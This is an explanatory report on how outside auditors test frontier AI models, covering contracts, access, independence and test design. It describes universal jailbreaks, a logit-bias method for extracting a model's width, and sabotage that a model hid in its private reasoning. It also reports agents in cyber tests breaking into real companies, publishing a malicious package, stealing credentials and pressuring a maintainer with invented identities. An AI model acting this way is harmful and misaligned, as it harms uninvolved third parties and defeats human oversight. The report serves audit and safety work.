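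Black-box access under a contract can still be much better than a customer's access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. Charnock and colleagues would class all of the model access as black-box, because METR saw only text the model produced.

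Grey-box access can make a rare flaw much easier to measure. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the chatbot's answer is a short number, the auditor can calculate the chance that it writes 50 milligrams instead of 5, provided that the product picks tokens according to those probabilities. Without access to the probabilities, the auditor would have to repeat the question thousands of times. The method is less useful for long answers, because a model can express the same dangerous advice in a huge number of ways.

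The owner has reason to hesitate, since these probabilities also helped Carlini's team work out the width of OpenAI's models. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers the deeper tools through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave the owner's servers. The contract can then permit whatever analysis the audit needs while forbidding the auditor to copy the model or pass on its design.

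How long testers have access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed. Owners reply that longer tests may delay a release, and that the model may change too much during testing for the results to still apply.

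A clause can deal with both problems. It should list each tool and document by name and start the 20 days when the access works. If the owner changes the model substantially during the test, the owner should tell the auditor and add time. The owner should also keep the tested version available afterwards so that someone else can check the result.

### What an audit can establish

An auditor with white-box access to one model may still know little about the company that runs it, so Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the company's systems and procedures as a whole. At the highest level, AAL-4,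 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require more non-public information and less reliance on the companies' statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so an audit under a contract signed today cannot establish with certainty that the owner has hidden nothing. An owner that advertises a successful audit as proof of its honesty is overstating what the audit shows.

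The parties should agree on the intended level before the work starts, because it determines what the auditor needs. If the owner of the medical chatbot wants a statement about its whole safety process, the auditor needs governance records and staff interviews as well as a model to question. The report should also state when its conclusions expire. A new filter or a connection to another database could make an accurate result misleading within days.

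### Contact with staff

Staff can tell an auditor which tests failed, which results surprised them and where to look next. A model's owner may worry that staff will also reveal unrelated secrets or present a guess as company policy. OpenAI has dealt with this by approving particular employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the Apollo Research team, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

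Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews reveal an evaluator's blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

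Apollo Research also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but OpenAI could also suppress a true and embarrassing statement by declining to confirm it. The rule is easier to accept because Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

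The pre-approved list is harder to defend. An employee with a serious concern may not be on it, and may not want the company to know about the conversation. The signatories of the September letter asked for candid one-to-one communication with relevant staff. A reasonable contract would allow private interviews with anyone who works on the systems under test. It would also give the owner a few days to correct factual errors before the auditor uses what interviewees said. The auditor should be free to leave out interviewees' names.

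### Keeping the owner's secrets

An auditor holding unreleased models and internal documents is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an API key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits on public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

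METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) suggests what an owner can reasonably demand. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename. Only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, partly because even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. METR also has outside experts review its security, and conducts tests and audits at least once a year.

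A small university group may not be able to afford all of this. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by a British defence think tank with support from Google, calls for common access tiers and weighs types of access against their security risks. Such tiers would give an owner less reason to impose the rules for full weights on someone who only reads test reports. Testers who work on the owner's premises and computers also have less to protect, though the owner can see more of their work.

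The confidentiality clause should say who may see the material, how they must store it, when they must delete it and how soon they must report a breach. It should exclude anything that is already public or that the tester can learn from an ordinary account. Otherwise the tester might lose the right to publish a flaw that any customer could find. The owner should also promise not to train its model on the tester's unpublished questions, because the model might then pass the next test without being any safer.

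### Payment

An owner that pays for an audit can fairly expect the auditor to finish it on time, but the payment also gives the auditor a reason to please the owner. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR also takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An owner could hurt METR by withdrawing those tokens, so they should be disclosed even though they are not money.

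Few testers can rely on donations as METR does. If the owner has to pay, the contract should fix the fee before work begins and make it due whatever the auditor finds. The signatories of the September letter also rule out any reward that depends on the findings. An auditor who hopes for a second contract would still have an incentive to be gentle. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they examine. For instance, an owner could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose its auditor.

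### Publication and redaction

METR's agreements in 2026 show how much a tester's right to publish can vary. For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR sent the four companies a courtesy draft a week before publication but did not need their approval. Its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol came under what it called a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell what an unrestricted version would have contained.

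Even the earlier agreement had large gaps. A company could silently leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its information, so the public might never have learned that an assessment had begun. Companies could redact any of their own non-public information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced the process. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR's openness about these compromises makes its report easier to judge, but a company that knows an evaluator needs its goodwill has an advantage in the next negotiation.

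The newer agreements with OpenAI limit redaction in different ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded team learns. The September letter would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in a few areas, such as security and personal privacy, and would set a time limit on the process.

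Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable. The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee will still receive the complete findings.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is an ordinary embargo, and reasonable if it has an end date. A fair contract would give the owner a fixed number of days to review a draft and correct factual errors. The owner could remove material only on listed grounds, such as trade secrets, personal data and instructions that would help an attacker. The auditor would mark each redaction, say whether it weakened the evidence, and publish when the time ran out. If the auditor found a transferable flaw, the contract should let them warn the other owners and the government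 before then.

### Liability and retaliation

Owners will want compensation if an auditor loses their secrets or damages a live system, and auditors need assurance that an honest but unwelcome report won't lead to a ruinous lawsuit. It makes sense for the owner to waive all claims over work within the agreed scope, and for the auditor to remain liable for carelessness and deliberate misuse. A small non-profit can't cover the losses of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the contract should cap the auditor's liability at a sum it can insure. It should also say who pays if a third party sues. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors, provided the auditors follow established good practice, so that they remain accountable.

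Besides suing, an owner can retaliate by cutting off access partway through an audit or declining to renew the contract. The letter's signatories want protection against retaliatory litigation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. A contract can allow the owner to end the audit early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and let the auditor announce that it ended and publish the results so far. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This helps with disagreements during the project, but a committee can't easily make a company invite the same evaluator back.

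An owner can also discipline employees who talk to an auditor, and those employees are not parties to the contract. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that, according to the company, they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this account. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

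The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and an employee may do so while trying to help an evaluator. But other employees may avoid evaluators if they can't tell what counts as mishandling. A contract could reduce this risk by stating which subjects staff may discuss and through which channels, and by forbidding the owner to punish anyone who follows those rules. The owner would then have to repeat that promise to its staff, because employees generally can't enforce a contract they didn't sign.

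### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for organisations that test AI systems, tried to set a common standard in December 2025 with AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators must have enough technical access to examine the characteristics they are assessing. The company under assessment must not control them financially or organisationally. They must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company or staff who also work for it or its direct competitors. A checklist records whether an evaluation meets these conditions. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

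Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only simultaneous jobs, so it misses an evaluator who has just left the company or hopes to join it. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure of the talks, but a less careful organisation could have answered the question correctly without mentioning them. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

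AEF-1's rule on control has a similar gap. It covers the company under assessment but not its competitors, so in principle Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025, though the announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over it. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Goodfire has reportedly had dealings with OpenAI too. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

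Bak-Coleman also criticises how the standard treats evaluators' families and friends, and donors who hold stakes in AI companies. These gaps look fairly easy to close. A longer look-back period and a question about job offers would deal with the employment cases, and the rule on control could cover competitors. The Forum had conceded in its September letter that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluation effective. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times for people moving between a company and its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions.

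Stricter rules would also reduce the already small number of qualified evaluators. Many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how at a frontier company or have friends who work at one. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors, and that METR has too few staff for the task. An owner can partly compensate for such ties by hiring several evaluators with different backgrounds and letting them publish their disagreements, as the September letter recommends. Disclosing the ties helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not remove the evaluator's reason to be lenient.

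More seriously, Bak-Coleman and Gyges both object that the owner controls future access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, a company can respond to a harsh report by letting the evaluator's contract expire.

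A contract can't fully solve this problem, because the owner can refuse to sign the next one, but a law could require access. In the European Union, draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would let the Commission demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the provider gives its employees. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would require AI companies to accept government evaluators inside their operations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

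## Carrying out the authorised test

Once the owner has agreed to a test, the tester turns the contract or policy into instructions people can follow during the test. For example, if a contract permits "testing of the chatbot", the tester still has to know which version to test, which accounts to use, and what to do if the chatbot opens a real patient's file.

### The written test plan

After outside tests of its models went wrong in the summer of 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed the parts of third-party testing that it would review. The list includes scope, requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, isolation, handling of credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and the reporting of incidents. It works well as an outline for a test plan. The auditor of the medical chatbot might fill one in like this:

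| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| In scope | A named version of the chatbot on a test server, and the copy of the drug database connected to it |
| Out of scope | The public chatbot, hospital networks, the cloud company's own systems and the rest of the internet |
| Query limit | 5,000 prompts, at most ten a minute |
| Data | Invented patients only; no opening or copying of real records |
| Stop if | Real personal data appears, a connection reaches an unlisted system, the service slows down, or the contact asks |
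| Log | Every prompt, answer, setting and network connection, with the time and the account |
| Contact | A named engineer and a deputy, whom the auditor can phone at any hour of the test |
| End | Test accounts expire automatically on the last day |

The query limit protects the owner's service, but a low limit can make the test worthless. Charnock and colleagues point out that the limits on an ordinary commercial account may prevent a statistically significant result. The auditor should work out how many prompts the test needs before agreeing to a limit. At ten prompts a minute, 5,000 prompts take a little over eight hours.

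A stop condition should be something that a person or a program can observe. A condition like "Stop if the test becomes dangerous" leaves the decision to somebody who wants to finish the work. The log helps the owner reproduce a flaw and helps the tester show that they stayed within scope. It will contain any dangerous answers the model gave, so it needs the same protection as the owner's other secrets. Charnock and colleagues also suggest appointing one person at the company to manage communication, so that the tester doesn't have to report an emergency to a general support address.

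An agent complicates the plan because it chooses its own actions. Unlike the human tester, it has not read the contract and has only its prompt and what it can reach over the network to go on. The plan should therefore list the systems the agent may attack and, separately, those it may only contact, for example to download a tool. The tester has to put both lists into the prompt and enforce them in the network settings.

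### Measuring a model's width from its outputs

Carlini and colleagues measured the width of OpenAI's models in 2024 and called their access black-box because any paying customer had it. Charnock and colleagues would now call part of that access grey-box because the interface returned probabilities as well as text.

Let g(p) be the h hidden values that a model of width h computes for a prompt p. The last layer multiplies these values by a matrix W, which has one row per token and h columns, to produce the list of scores z = W·g(p). If a tester makes the lists for n prompts the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden values for those prompts.

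The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. A product of two matrices never has a higher rank than either of them. W has h columns and H has h rows, so their product Q has rank at most h. The rank equals h if W and H both have rank h, which is nearly always true once the tester has sent at least h varied prompts.

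Take a toy model with six tokens and a width of two. It turns each prompt into two hidden values, a and b, and gives the six tokens the scores a, b, a + b, a − b, 2a + b and a + 2b. The tester can see only the scores:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 18 |

The list for prompt 2 is not a multiple of the list for prompt 1, so the rank is at least two. The tester then checks whether the third list equals x times the first plus y times the second. Tokens 1 and 2 give the equations 2x + y = 4 and x + 3y = 7, so x = 1 and y = 2. These multipliers also give the right scores for the other four tokens: 3 + 8 = 11, 1 − 4 = −3, 5 + 10 = 15 and 4 + 14 = 18. The third list is therefore a combination of the first two and does not raise the rank. If every further list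 is also such a combination, the width is two.

The tester could have found this out with scores for only three tokens. In general, the tester needs scores for slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary, so the measurement takes less work.

Computers round their numbers, so in a real model the lists never combine exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of Q, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. These values are large for real directions and tiny for those created by rounding errors, so the width is the number of values before the sudden drop. For five of the six open models whose widths they could check, the result was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but measured 757 because, the team found, it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

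The same calculation recovers the matrix W, but only up to an unknown h-by-h transformation. In the toy case, the tester would learn how the six tokens relate to one another, but not which hidden value is a and which is b. This last layer is a small part of a large model. Its width is more informative, because wider models usually have more parameters, and companies often keep the parameter count secret.

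OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. The team could raise a token's score so that the interface returned its probability, then correct for the bias. They spent less than $200 to find the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a newer model than ada and babbage, but did not publish the figure. They estimated that recovering the model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

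The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Later attempts to copy models through ordinary access have concentrated on the models' behaviour. eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes* describes one such campaign, in which the copiers needed Gemini's answers, not its weights. Restricting the numbers an interface returns does not prevent this kind of copying, because the interface must still return answers.

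### What government testers found

In July 2025 the US government's CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to learn the system's architecture, then attacked the released version. It found two new security vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent's model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

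CAISI reported the attack immediately and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The fix was probably fast partly because the attack chain depended on conventional software bugs, which engineers can correct directly. A tester who looked only at the software, or only at the model, would have missed the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through both releases that summer. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies, and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for danger, and OpenAI turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

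UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the filters. It published no repair times. The two teams met roughly every week, and UK AISI attacked the improved version after each round. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many of the monitoring system's flags. Someone without the institute's privileges would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

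Both agencies also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for detecting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the agencies had access to models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and to the scores the filters gave each exchange. Testers can use these scores to tell when a refused attempt nearly succeeded, which an ordinary user cannot see. The agencies found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually, but one led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that particular jailbreak. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took.

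These are the companies' accounts of their own repairs, and both companies wanted to show that the partnerships worked. UK AISI and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, both referred readers to the companies' posts, so they evidently did not object to them. But outsiders cannot check how serious the remaining flaws were.

Later tests suggest that the safeguards have improved but are still not secure. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025) summarised a report in which UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The Decoder reported that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem in the version it deployed prevented the institute from checking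 the final repair. A test plan can guard against this by reserving time and a working copy of the system for a retest.

In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, UK AISI again reports finding universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often after only hours of work. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best attack from that search initially succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after OpenAI added more defences. This is good evidence that OpenAI can block an attack it knows about, but much weaker evidence that it can block attacks other people will devise.

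The same caution applies to more recent figures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. When Anthropic announced its next generation of classifiers, it reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for them. Both results are encouraging, but neither company can know how long they will last.

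### Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

UK AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no confirmed sabotage when the model started a task from the beginning. When the institute placed the model in the middle of tasks in which sabotage was already under way, the model continued it in about 1 per cent of runs. In 76 per cent of those cases, the model discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but did not mention it in the answer a user would see.

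A tester who could read only the answers would have missed most of these cases. But UK AISI had the full reasoning only for GPT-5.6 Sol, not for the two earlier models it tested, so it advised caution about comparisons that relied on the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol also sometimes wrote that it was probably being evaluated, which weakens any conclusion about how it behaves in normal use.

A model's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of its answer. With white-box access, a tester can examine the numbers inside the model as it works and change them to see how the answer is affected. Suppose the medical chatbot recommends 50 milligrams of a drug when the right dose is 5. It may have learned the wrong dose in training, or misread "5.0" in a doctor's note as "50". The tester can record the model's internal activity while it reads a note with "5" instead, and substitute that for the activity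 that "5.0" produced. If the answer changes to 5 milligrams, the model probably misread the note. The owner can then fix how the product formats numbers instead of retraining the model on drug doses.

With white-box access, a tester can also see which safeguard is working. GPT-5.6 Sol has a monitor that checks its internal activity for patterns associated with harmful content. When the monitor detects one, the product pauses the answer while a second system checks it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. If the monitor raises a false alarm, an ordinary user may notice only a short delay. A tester who can see the internal activity could count the false alarms and, more importantly, look for harmful answers that the monitor missed.

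Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers who can use a model's internal activity attack it more effectively than those who can only query it. Few outsiders have been able to do this with a commercial model, because evaluators often get only black-box access, so the public record contains far more about what testers can achieve with grey-box tools than about what they would find with complete access.

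### The Irregular incident

Irregular is a security firm that tests models for AI companies before release. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of information, the flag, on a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

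In one exercise, a model plays a malicious employee who tries to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a name for the company and did not notice that it matched a real but little-known internet domain. The model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, but the test machines had internet access, and in a few runs the models attacked the real domain instead.

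Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and took credentials from it. It also gained access to a database of several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

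OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a real website, then found and used credentials for the site. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, apparently without retrieving any information.

Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public had mistaken one badly configured test environment for four companies losing control of four models. This is largely right, and Irregular also attributes the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. However, Anthropic says its three incidents happened in three different fictional scenarios. They shared the unintended internet connection. A better choice of company name would have prevented only some of the break-ins.

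In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. In practice, a tester cannot rely on a model to notice when it has left the test.

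### Seven weeks of separate statements

Anthropic, not Irregular or the victims, discovered the break-ins. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident in which its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. It eventually searched 141,006 runs and found six that had reached real organisations' systems. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

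Irregular then told the other owners, which made public statements at different times:

| Owner | When it learned of the problem | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | First week of August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm had refused to say whether other clients were affected. Six weeks later, the public learned that Google was one of them. Irregular published its own account only after all the affected clients had commented, and said it had waited out of respect for their procedures.

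Some delay was justified, because the organisations whose systems the models had entered needed time to change their passwords and repair the damage. But Irregular says it had corrected the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, so silence about the other clients protected no one from it. Anthropic's post had already named Irregular and described the open connection, which gave other testers enough information to check their own systems. The later silence mainly kept the public from learning that one supplier had caused the same problem at four companies. A contract can avoid this by letting the tester announce a fault in its own environment, without naming clients, once the victims have had a fixed time to respond.

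The victims had not consented to any of this, and the AI companies could not consent for them. Martin noted that questions about legal liability remained unanswered.

### Checks that would have caught it

The simplest check is to try to reach the internet from the test machine before the exercise begins. If the test is meant to be isolated, every attempt should fail. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the firm had fixed the problem the same day. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months.

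The tester should repeat this check before every run, because somebody may change the network between runs. Invented domain names also need repeated checks, because a domain that nobody owns today may belong to a real business next month. Irregular now recommends checking for such overlaps continually. Testers can also use the endings .test and .example, which the internet's naming rules reserve so that they never lead to a real site, but a model may recognise these endings and behave as it would in a test.

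Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up. A single page signed by both could have stated whether the machines had internet access and who had confirmed it. The models' prompt should match that page. Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if the prompt had said that the internet was available, and that they probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in and out of scope. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, so an owner that wants a reliable test has to allow time for the setup as well as the runs.

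Monitoring during the test would have limited the damage. In an isolated test, any connection to an outside address is a fault, and a program can stop the run automatically when it detects one. Irregular argues that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity, and fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. That is a good explanation of why a person reading transcripts might miss an incident, but it is a less convincing objection to an automatic check, which doesn't have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

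Once Anthropic searched its old runs for signs of internet access, it found all three incidents in about a day. If it had run the same search after each batch of tests, it could have warned the first victim months earlier.

Some tests need the internet because real attackers use it to find tools and information. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in August that AI companies and security firms were reconsidering how to run these tests. UK AISI had learned about the risk of online testing in July. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise in which it had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the owners' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

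In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. They detected it through general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

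UK AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and which systems were out of bounds, but not how they could use the internet. In several runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible by the intended route. The institute suspects this led the agents to use more extreme methods, though some misbehaved even with the correct instructions. It now checks that its tasks have a permitted solution, and is building tools that can block an action during a run. Staff must also justify each decision to allow internet access. If an agent needs to download tools, the tester could copy the ones it is likely to need to a local server beforehand, or allow it to connect only to a short list of sites and prevent it from posting there.

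## Measuring the flaw, grading it and writing the report

A tester who sees a medical chatbot recommend 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5 has seen only one bad answer, and the owner will want to know how often this happens, under what conditions, and how urgently to deal with it. Some of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied excluded AI flaws because they are hard to reproduce, so a tester with good figures is harder to turn away.

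### Counting attempts and failures

The tester should first keep constant everything that could change the answer, including the exact model version, the system prompt, any connected tools, and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Each attempt should start in a new chat, because earlier messages can affect later answers. The access route matters too. Longpre and colleagues point out that people use Claude through its website, its programming interface and other companies' products, in several versions and modes. Developers who spoke to them said they need to know which of these the tester used, and in which country.

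An outside tester cannot control all of this on a public chatbot, because the owner may change the model without notice. The tester can at least record the time of each attempt so the owner can work out which version was running.

The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a success, meaning an attempt in which the flaw appears. This is easy for a wrong dose but harder for a jailbreak, because a model may give instructions that look dangerous and don't work. A second person can judge the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

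Suppose the tester asks the chatbot the same question 200 times and gets 18 wrong doses. The observed rate is 9 per cent, but another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different count. The tester should therefore report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments.

The Wilson interval works well for this kind of count. If the true rate is p, the share of successes in n attempts typically differs from p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). The interval contains every p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of p. For an observed share of 9 per cent, it runs from 5.8 to 13.8 per cent. If the true rate were 5.8 per cent, the standard error would be about 1.65 percentage points, and 9 per cent would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors too high. If the true rate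 were 13.8 per cent, the standard error would be about 2.44 points, and 9 per cent would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors too low.

The tester can calculate both ends directly. With p̂ for the observed share and z for 1.96, they are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 successes in 200 attempts, this gives 9.8 per cent plus or minus 4.0. A simpler method, which takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 9 per cent, gives 5.0 to 13.0 per cent. It fails when the flaw doesn't appear in any attempt, because it then gives a range from zero to zero, as if the tester were certain that the flaw never occurs.

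Either calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to produce a wrong dose. Suppose the 200 attempts consisted of ten wordings of the question, each used 20 times, and one wording produced all 18 wrong doses. That wording fails 90 per cent of the time and the other nine may never fail, so the 9 per cent average describes none of them. The tester should report each wording separately.

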